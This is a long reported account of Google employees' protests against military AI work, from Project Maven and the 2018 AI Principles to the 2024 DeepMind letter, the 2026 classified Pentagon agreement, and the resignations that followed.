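# Employee protest against military AI at Google: Project Maven in 2018 and the DeepMind letter of 2024

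## What happened at Google over Project Maven in 2018, and why did the company give way?

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme, begun in April 2017, that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage and, in later years, to support targeting. Google worked on it from September 2017 until March 2019. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned over it. On 1 June the company told staff that it would let the contract lapse. Six years later nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asked their leaders to end military access to the laboratory's technology, but got none of what they asked for.

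People who object to what their organisation does can try to change it from within by argument, petition, bargaining or protest (voice). They can also leave, or credibly threaten to (exit).

### The programme and Google's part in it

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The new team was to automate, or at least speed up, the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, starting with computer vision algorithms that detect and classify objects in the footage and alert an analyst. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports what Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the team, told a conference that year. The software would look for 38 classes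 of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He saw no way to build it without commercial partners, and he said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

How far does that kind of help stand from killing? Much of the later quarrel at Google turned on this. A company spokesperson maintained that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But analysts had already used Maven's early tools for drone strikes against Islamic State little more than six months after the programme began, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Both descriptions can be true. A person did look at what the software flagged, and the person was looking for things to bomb. (Those first strikes probably owed nothing to Google, whose own schedule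 had Air Force analysts starting to test its product in June 2018.)

Google worked on Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia, and had no direct contract with the Pentagon. This arrangement kept its name out of public view. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist, told Marketplace that Google's name never appears in the federal procurement records. In September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) made her emails public the following May.

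In public Google described its contribution as open-source software. Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that this made the protesters' case harder, because the military could go on using such software whether or not Google took its money. An internal timeline among the documents that The Intercept obtained suggests that Google was also doing custom engineering for the military. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped to lead Maven, met 50 members of the Google team working on it. A week later Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product. The engineers were building detection, classification and some tracking, working with the military to improve the user interface, and thinking about "more challenging use-cases".

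### The campaign

Several senior engineers objected internally before most of the company had heard of Maven, as Kowitt found in *Inside Google's Civil War* (2019), which draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees. In late February 2018, Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer with a record of winning arguments with management, drew wider attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to colleagues quoted in the AI Now Institute's extract from *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers who read about it feared that the technology would be used to select people for killing. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and became one of the campaign's best-known figures, thought that silence would set a precedent. She later said that if the company could do this with no internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

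Fong-Jones believed that employees should not leak confidential product information, but others talked to the press. On 6 March, Conger and Cameron (2018) disclosed the contract in a Gizmodo article, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, relying on employees who had followed the argument on an internal mailing list the week before.

Management at first tried to talk the matter through. At a weekly all-hands meeting in March, an employee said she had left a job at the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could tell executives that this was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, replied that being able to ask the question there was already a powerful voice. Organisers, evidently unsatisfied, made sure that somebody asked about Maven every week, handed out stickers, circulated mocking memes and kept a tally of colleagues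 who quit. A few employees went on what they called interview strikes, refusing to help recruit staff.

In the Maven petition, a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees demanded that Google cancel the contract at once, and that it draft, publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Besides objecting on moral grounds, they argued that Maven would do lasting damage to Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when it reached the New York Times in early April, a figure that Fox Business' *Google workers protest company’s Pentagon work* repeats. It had close to 4,000 by the middle of May and nearly 5,000 in June, or about one in twenty of the just over 100,000 employees that Kowitt gives for Google and its parent company in 2019.

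In April Google also held a formal debate on the contract for staff, three times in a single day. The participants were Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business and had defended the contract; Whittaker, who opposed it; and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and by then a Google vice-president. An attendee at the company's sessions on Maven told Gizmodo that speakers had talked at length about how hard it was to write a policy for the ethical use of machine learning. Google had promised its employees such a policy within weeks, but they had not seen one by mid-May.

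Outside pressure grew at about the same time. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, started a petition asking Google, IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work. In mid-May more than 90 researchers in AI, ethics and computer science published an open letter calling on Google to leave Maven, back an international treaty against autonomous weapons, and commit never to use the personal data it collects for military purposes. According to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, its authors included Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified on such weapons at the United Nations, and Lilly Irani, a professor who had once worked at Google. By the start of June more than 700 academics had signed the letter.

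The resignations became public in the same week in May. Gizmodo counted about a dozen and called them the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of those who left objected to AI in drone warfare or to military work of any kind. Others complained that executives had grown secretive and stopped listening, or cited Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. Many recorded their reasons in a shared internal document. One told Gizmodo that they had realised they could no longer honestly recommend working at Google to anyone, and had then wondered why they were still there.

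The best-supported figure for the resignations is about a dozen. Reports at the time of Google's decision vary only between "nearly a dozen" and "at least a dozen", but retellings soon inflated the number. Jacobin (2018) reported "dozens" of resignations within days of the announcement.

That announcement came on Friday 1 June, at the cloud division's weekly staff meeting. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract that we did," Greene told employees, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The contract would end in March 2019, and there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The petitioners had asked for immediate cancellation, but work would continue for another nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported that day that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI contracts. Within a week, Google published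 its AI Principles in answer to the demand for a policy.

### What the contract was worth

Greene told employees after the disclosure that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black's email of September 2017 had put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. The published emails contain no explanation for the difference between the $9 million and $15 million figures.

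The third figure is quoted most often. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected its own revenue from Maven to rise to $250 million a year, and many later accounts have repeated that interpretation.

This is probably a misreading. Black was writing about the programme, and "spend" and "budgeted" describe what a customer pays. Congress gave all of Maven $131 million for fiscal 2018, as Doubleday reported in *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'* (2018), after the Pentagon had asked for only $31 million. Funding reached $221 million in fiscal 2020, according to Defense Daily, and the request for the following year was $250 million, almost exactly Black's number. To earn that much, Google would have needed nearly all of the programme's funding near its planned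 peak, leaving almost nothing for ECS Federal, Amazon or anyone else. Black was writing more than two years before that request, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, $250 million is far more plausible as the Pentagon's total spending than as Google's income. Google's $15 million over 18 months comes to $10 million a year, about a thirteenth of what Congress gave Maven in fiscal 2018.

If Black's number is right, Greene understated the contract by $6 million, not by a factor of nearly thirty. Her more serious omission was that Google's sales team saw Maven as a way to win more government work. Black told colleagues that the programme was "directly related" to a memo she had sent about moving the Defense Department to the cloud. The Intercept plausibly connects this with the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, a cloud deal worth $10 billion over ten years that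 the Pentagon had announced in the same week. Black also reported that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the security certification that Google's cloud needed for government work, and called this "priceless".

### Why Google let it lapse

Fortune (2026) wrote that the employee backlash had forced Google to give up Maven. This is the usual account, and the best single piece of evidence for it is a remark Greene reportedly made to her staff on 1 June. She said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes the passage from Gizmodo, and Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) has a slightly milder version. Both draw on the same Gizmodo story, which relied on three unnamed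 attendees, so they are not independent evidence. The remark is also a paraphrase, and in the direct quotes that survive, Greene gave no reason except timing.

Even so, the remark deserves a fair amount of weight. Greene had pushed for the contract and defended it to hostile colleagues, so she had little to gain by telling them that the protest had hurt. Her remark also fits what colleagues had feared before the protest began. In the September 2017 emails Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that the contract was "red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google". She worried about a story that Google was secretly building weapons while she and Greene were promoting a "humanistic" AI. Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether it wouldn't be better to release it on Google's own terms. Google never did, and the story that broke in March 2018 was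 very close to the one Li had described, with the added objection that Google had kept the contract secret.

The executives' fear of bad publicity is therefore well documented. It is much less clear whether that fear was a separate cause from employee pressure, because the employees supplied most of the publicity. They talked to Gizmodo, somebody gave the petition to the New York Times, somebody gave the sales team's emails to The Intercept, and the resignations were news because the people resigning worked at Google. Press coverage then brought in the academics, and probably more signatures. The published evidence cannot show what Google would have done if equally angry staff had kept the dispute inside the company, or if the headlines had been just as bad but the staff had been content. The timing does not settle the question either. In mid-May Gizmodo saw little sign that the company was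 changing its position. The emails appeared on 31 May and Greene made her announcement the next morning, but a company of Google's size is unlikely to have made such a decision overnight, and that week it was already telling reporters that its forthcoming principles would rule out the use of AI in weapons.

The loss of staff is less convincing as a direct cause. Google had tens of thousands of employees and could replace a dozen in a day or two. Some may have been hard to spare. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who quit over Maven, told Kowitt that her work would have enabled later stages of the project. Executives had more reason to fear another hundred departures, or graduates choosing other employers, and the employees who wrote the petition and the interview strikers both played on that fear. Yet no published figure shows that applications fell or that candidates turned Google down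 over Maven. If departures influenced Google in 2018, they did so mostly through the threat of further losses and through news coverage.

Pichai offered a different explanation. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a New York Times conference later that year, adding that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. A chief executive has a motive for saying so, since admitting that a petition worked could encourage another. But he may have been partly right. Senior engineers had objected before there was a petition, and a few specialists whom Google could not easily replace may have influenced him more than thousands of signatures from elsewhere in the company. In that case employees would still have changed the decision by speaking up, but fewer of them and in private. Their names and what they told him are not public.

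Greene's words leave open the possibility that Google would have let the 18-month contract expire even without the protest, but evidence from the Pentagon's side makes this seem less likely. Congress had just quadrupled Maven's budget, so there was money for an extension. Inside Defense also found Pentagon officials debating how to continue after Google's announcement, which suggests they had not planned for Google to leave. Pentagon documents might settle the question, but Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the controversy, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

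Money helps explain how Google withdrew from Maven better than why it did. At $10 million a year the contract was trivial to Google, and by letting it expire the company gave up only a possible extension and broke no agreement. The larger financial risk was to future work. If the sales team was right that Maven would help Google win the Pentagon's cloud business, leaving endangered a share of $10 billion, and a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to sit out the bad press. That Google left anyway suggests that the backlash weighed heavily with its executives, though they may instead have judged that they could drop Maven and still compete for the rest. Greene reportedly said that Google took on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, which implied that its interest had since faded, but on the day she spoke her division was still trying to win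 JEDI.

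## What did the 2018 retreat change, and how long did it last?

The petitioners had asked Google to cancel the Maven contract and to publish a policy against building warfare technology of any kind. Google met each demand in part. It let the contract run to its end in March 2019, and on 7 June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which ruled out only weapons and some surveillance and kept the military as a customer. The weapons pledge lasted about six years and eight months.

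### What the AI Principles ruled out

Most of the document is a list of general objectives, such as social benefit and testing for safety. Google's answer to the petition comes afterwards, in a list of applications it would not pursue. The company would not build weapons, or any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. If a technology only carried a risk of harm, Google would go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

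Much depends on the words "principal" and "directly". The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone footage is to find vehicles, and Google had always maintained that its work on Maven was non-offensive. On that reading, the principles allowed Google to sign the same contract again, and only Greene's separate promise of "no follow-on" ruled this out. The surveillance clause is even looser because it refers to norms without identifying any. Google added that it would keep working with the military in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help. Kelleher (2018) reported the news that evening under a fair headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

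The petitioners had also asked for enforcement, but the document contains no procedure for applying the principles, gives employees no role and does not mention contractors. Google also declared "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

Even so, the principles seem to have influenced a large decision within months. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the company's later dealings with the Pentagon, credits the withdrawal to the 2018 commitments. They were probably not the whole reason. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. It may therefore have doubted that it could win, in which case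 it gave up little by withdrawing.

### Maven without Google

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long record of government work, took over from Google, while ECS Federal, the prime contractor Google had worked under, continued to lead the integration of AI into the programme. Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for Palantir's Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. Google's sales team had estimated Google's share of Maven at $15 million.

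The programme also took on a larger role in choosing and striking targets. It now combines drone video with satellite images, radar and intercepted communications, proposes targets, and can transmit a human decision to fire directly to a weapon. The Pentagon says it supported airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven, by then running Anthropic's language model Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Colonel Cukor had said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon. By 2026 the software was suggesting and ranking targets, though people still approved them.

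Defenders of military work see this history as a strong argument against what the protesters did. Robert Work had created Maven because he worried about China's progress in military AI. If he was right to worry, an American company that refuses such work leaves the programme in place, passes it to a less scrupulous supplier and perhaps slows the United States down. Defence officials also object that soldiers answer to elected politicians and the law, while nobody elected Google's engineers or its chief executive. The Pentagon made a similar argument in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, saying that commercial companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime or in preparing for war, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

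Turner answers both objections. He concedes that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did. But he thinks that if Google had shown independence early, OpenAI and Anthropic might have joined it in a common position, and that a second large company defying the administration would have emboldened the rest of the industry. He also denies that helping an elected government means meeting every demand it makes. Google could agree to missile defence, refuse untargeted profiling of citizens, and lobby Congress for the missing safeguards. Turner doubts that the law is much of a limit, since the Pentagon had claimed that killing more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela was lawful.

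The defence officials were right that Maven would go ahead without Google. Turner's hope for a coalition is harder to judge because nobody has tried one. Google acted alone when it left Maven in 2018, and so did Anthropic when it refused in 2026. The retreat did have one lasting effect on the Pentagon. In a passage that Turner quotes, the New York Times reported in March 2026 that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests eight years earlier, and they feared it might do so again.

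### The way back

Google's return to large defence contracts began with cloud computing. In December 2022, a little over four years after giving up on JEDI, it won a share of JEDI's replacement, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Staff who objected were by then finding it harder to organise, if Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, is right. She told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had learned from the affair to "crack down on internal communication", and had shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Those lists had helped spread the news of Maven in 2018. Laura Nolan no longer works at Google, so some of this may be second-hand. Even so, in February 2026 Turner could still post an appeal in a DeepMind discussion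 channel and get more than 125 approving reactions. But he understood that Google disapproved of organising openly in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and privately asked them to sign a petition.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Google replaced the outright bans with a promise to weigh benefits against harms, much as it had always promised to do for technologies that were merely risky. According to Turner, Hassabis later insisted to staff that the principles had not changed, and Turner replied that a principle is something one commits to in advance. There may be good reasons to drop a promise not to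 build weapons, but Turner has the better argument, because a promise to think carefully before building them is a different commitment.

Google then took on more military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that runs on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In March 2026 Google began supplying the Pentagon's three million staff with AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets.

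### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

That left classified work, which more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse in a letter on 27 April 2026. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents. Google confirmed the next day that it had made a deal.

Google has said little about the details, so the terms come from press reports. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, which handle mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause under which the Pentagon should not use the model for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and the choice of targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The contract does not define "appropriate", and experts told Beatrice Nolan that the wording places no enforceable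 duty on the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

That last term is unusual. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard inside the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought Google's terms were more permissive, but cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public and that other clauses might undo its assurances.

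The word "lawful" may not rule out much surveillance. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that current law already allows American agencies to buy data about people from brokers and feed it to an AI system. In practice, this would be mass surveillance of Americans.

A classified network has no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems, so the company cannot see what its customer asks the model or does with the answers. This was the main argument of the employees who signed, and they concluded that "the only way" to keep Google clear of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was "to reject any classified workloads". Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted full disclosure of existing Pentagon contracts and a standing ethics board with employees on it. In 2018 a Google spokesperson could describe what the company's software did for Maven, but by 2026, as Turner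 points out, even Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether Claude had contributed to an air strike that hit a girls' school in Iran.

The signatories' concern about monitoring was well founded, but refusing all classified work may not have been the only remedy. Turner signed the letter even though he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had already drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, including audits designed to respect military secrecy and a review body inside Google. Experts in military and surveillance law had given him encouraging comments on the draft. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms. Google would then have had to turn down the work or sign without them, so the practical choice may have been close to the one in the letter.

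Management conceded nothing. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said the main response to employees' worries had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. She resigned in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, and that many colleagues had not heard of the agreement because Google had never clearly told them about it. A third of the original signatories had withheld their names for fear of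 retaliation.

### What refusal cost by 2026

By the time Google signed, Anthropic had refused similar terms. The company held a $200 million Pentagon contract and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When talks broke down at the end of February, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved to bar military contractors from doing any business with it. He later narrowed this to a ban on using Claude in Pentagon work, but Turner thinks the first announcement had already frightened customers.

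Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. That figure is a guess, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the $10 million a year that Google gave up by leaving Maven. A company that refused in 2026 risked a government campaign against its existing business, in addition to the loss of future sales that Google had risked in 2018.

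The courts have given Anthropic only partial relief. The Pentagon had relied on two designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Google had to decide before either ruling, and a Pentagon memo in January had given all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use".

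Meanwhile, a refusal by Google could achieve less because its rivals were willing to work with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day that Anthropic's ultimatum expired, and xAI signed as well. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With so many suppliers, the Pentagon could have done without Google fairly easily, and could have punished it without much harm to itself. Being hard to replace did not protect a company either. Defence leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how indispensable Anthropic was, according to the headline of Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, but they blacklisted the company anyway.

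Fear of the same treatment probably made Google more willing to sign. But it cannot explain the whole reversal, because Google had been rebuilding its defence business for more than three years before Hegseth acted against Anthropic.

### The drone swarm contest

On 28 April, the day Google confirmed the agreement, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed that the company had left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build technology for commanders to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, about two weeks before the Anthropic ultimatum and more than ten weeks before the employees' letter, so the withdrawal cannot have been a concession to that letter. The Next Web's headline mistakenly put the withdrawal on the same day as the deal.

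Google's decision to drop out of the Pentagon drone swarm contest followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the story at greater length, adds that several employees working on the bid were disappointed and that it is unclear how many others at Google knew about it. There is no published evidence that staff protested against the project.

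The 2018 protests may still have had an indirect influence. In its original AI Principles, Google committed to considering whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions, and its two decisions in 2026 fit that distinction. It would sell the Pentagon access to a general model but would not build a control system for drone swarms, and its spokesperson defended the classified deal by saying it did not include custom models. If the reviewers were applying the old test, part of the 2018 policy outlasted the weapons pledge. But the test is weak on a classified network, where the Pentagon can use a general model for targeting without telling Google. Not every company with limits on weapons work drew the line in the same place. Anthropic also entered the drone contest, after judging its proposal compatible with its own red lines, but the Pentagon did not choose it.

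## What did Google DeepMind staff ask for in 2024, and what did they get?

Google DeepMind staff had an older and stricter promise than the AI Principles. DeepMind was an independent London laboratory until Google bought it in 2014, and its leaders made a ban on military use part of the sale. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Demis Hassabis's account of the agreement: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That wording would have barred Google from selling DeepMind's work to an army even for harmless purposes, whereas the AI Principles always allowed such sales. In 2018 the laboratory and its founders also signed a public pledge to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons.

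### How the promise lost its force

DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology. The board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles. The laboratory kept a good deal of independence for some years, but in 2021 its leaders tried and failed to secure more. According to Turner, Hassabis wanted to remove DeepMind from Google's control and give it a semi-independent board, and Sundar Pichai refused. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other AI team.

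Google also built DeepMind's technology into its cloud software, which it sold to governments and militaries. One employee told TIME in April 2024 that DeepMind might once have been unhappy about defence contracts, but "this isn't really our decision any more". The staff probably could not legally enforce the 2014 terms either, because an acquisition agreement binds the buyer and the sellers. Hassabis, the best-known seller, now ran the laboratory for Google.

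Project Nimbus was the contract that troubled them most. Under this $1.2 billion deal, made in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms bar both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. In 2022 The Intercept obtained training materials that offered Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, Google tools for face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis". In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with the Israeli military under Nimbus.

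Google says Nimbus serves ministries on its ordinary commercial cloud and is not "directed at" sensitive, classified or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. That may be accurate, since an army also has to store payroll and personnel files, but Google may be unable to verify it. Several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what its government customers do. It would therefore struggle to tell whether one of them was breaking its ban on using its products for violence.

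### The letter and the answer

About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the letter, which was dated 16 May 2024. They wrote that it was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", and they named no military, but nearly all the articles they linked to were about the war in Gaza. They cited TIME's report on the Israeli contract, as well as allegations that Israel's military was using AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza, and that Israel required its weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. Leaving Gaza out of the text probably made it easier for colleagues who disagreed about the war to sign. It also kept the argument on Google's own commitments.

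They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a governance body to prevent such use in future.

The signatories argued that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the AI Principles. This overstated what the principles ruled out. Their criticism of Google's statement about Nimbus was stronger. One signatory told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". The signatories pointed out that Google had described what the contract was "directed at" without denying that its technology enabled violence or surveillance outside international norms.

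Ending military access would have been difficult. DeepMind's leaders did not run the cloud business, and if Breese has the Nimbus terms right, Google could not have cut off the Israeli defence ministry without breaking its contract. Google had no such excuse on the other two demands. It could have examined its customer list, though it might not have been able to see what a ministry did with its software. The reported terms of Nimbus also did not prevent it from creating a body to oversee future sales.

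DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that cloud customers were legally bound by Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. She said she was proud of the company's record on responsible AI, and that it was why she had joined and stayed.

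Her assurance about weapons covered only what DeepMind would make, but the signatories were worried about what customers might do with technology it had already made. On that point she offered them a policy that Google could barely monitor. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had met none of the demands. "We have received no meaningful response from leadership," one of them said. The following February, Google dropped its weapons pledge.

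### Turner's private campaign

Turner tried a different method in 2026. In January, after federal officers killed two people, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the immigration agencies. In late February he turned to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" of AI models. *Why I left Google DeepMind* explains his reasoning. Google had already ignored a large petition about the immigration contracts, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He thought they would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might care about losing a few people they could not replace.

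Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a joint leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised the immigration agencies. When Turner first wrote to him, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition to Dean, and lined up several senior employees who indicated they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

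In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, as Turner had urged him to. His signature is the clearest effect of the campaign. A former official told the New York Times that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to officials' doubts about relying on the company.

Turner wanted Dean to go further and tell Pichai that Dean would leave if Google signed. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head the review body described in Turner's draft contract terms. Turner meant the proposal to be hard to refuse. Google Cloud would hold two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. It would only advise, but if Google's leaders overrode its advice, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose this. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

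On 1 April he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. When he explained that Google might sign much sooner, the senior staff stopped replying. Other senior managers had assured him throughout March that the leadership would never accept such terms. He learned of the 2026 Pentagon agreement from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. and left the company on 9 June.

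At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to seek a statement of support for companies under government pressure. His organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, promised to poll its members on the statement, but according to Turner it held no poll and issued no statement.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, since a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least some binding terms. This is possible, but the deal's terms are weak evidence for it. Google may have feared the Pentagon more than it feared losing Dean, or the Pentagon may have refused any binding limits. Dean did leave on 5 August, the same day Hassabis announced he would step down as chief executive and become chairman. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge,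 but concedes that no public information connects it with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) places it in a run of damaging exits, at a time when delayed models and a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" had hurt morale.

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but later decided it was more useful to build trust and keep a say in Google's decisions. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that a person with a say in those decisions faces the same crunch with worse incentives and less transparency, and that Hassabis's involvement produced no binding limit in the Pentagon deal. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse. If he did, staff had no way of knowing, and in 2024 they had asked for a body whose work would not depend on one executive's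 private influence.

### Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently. She told Breese she had known nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined, and learned of its role in Gaza while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act, and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

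Biddle reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026. Another DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier that month. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces his BBC interview, in which he said Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, has dedicated channels for staff concerns and forbids retaliation.

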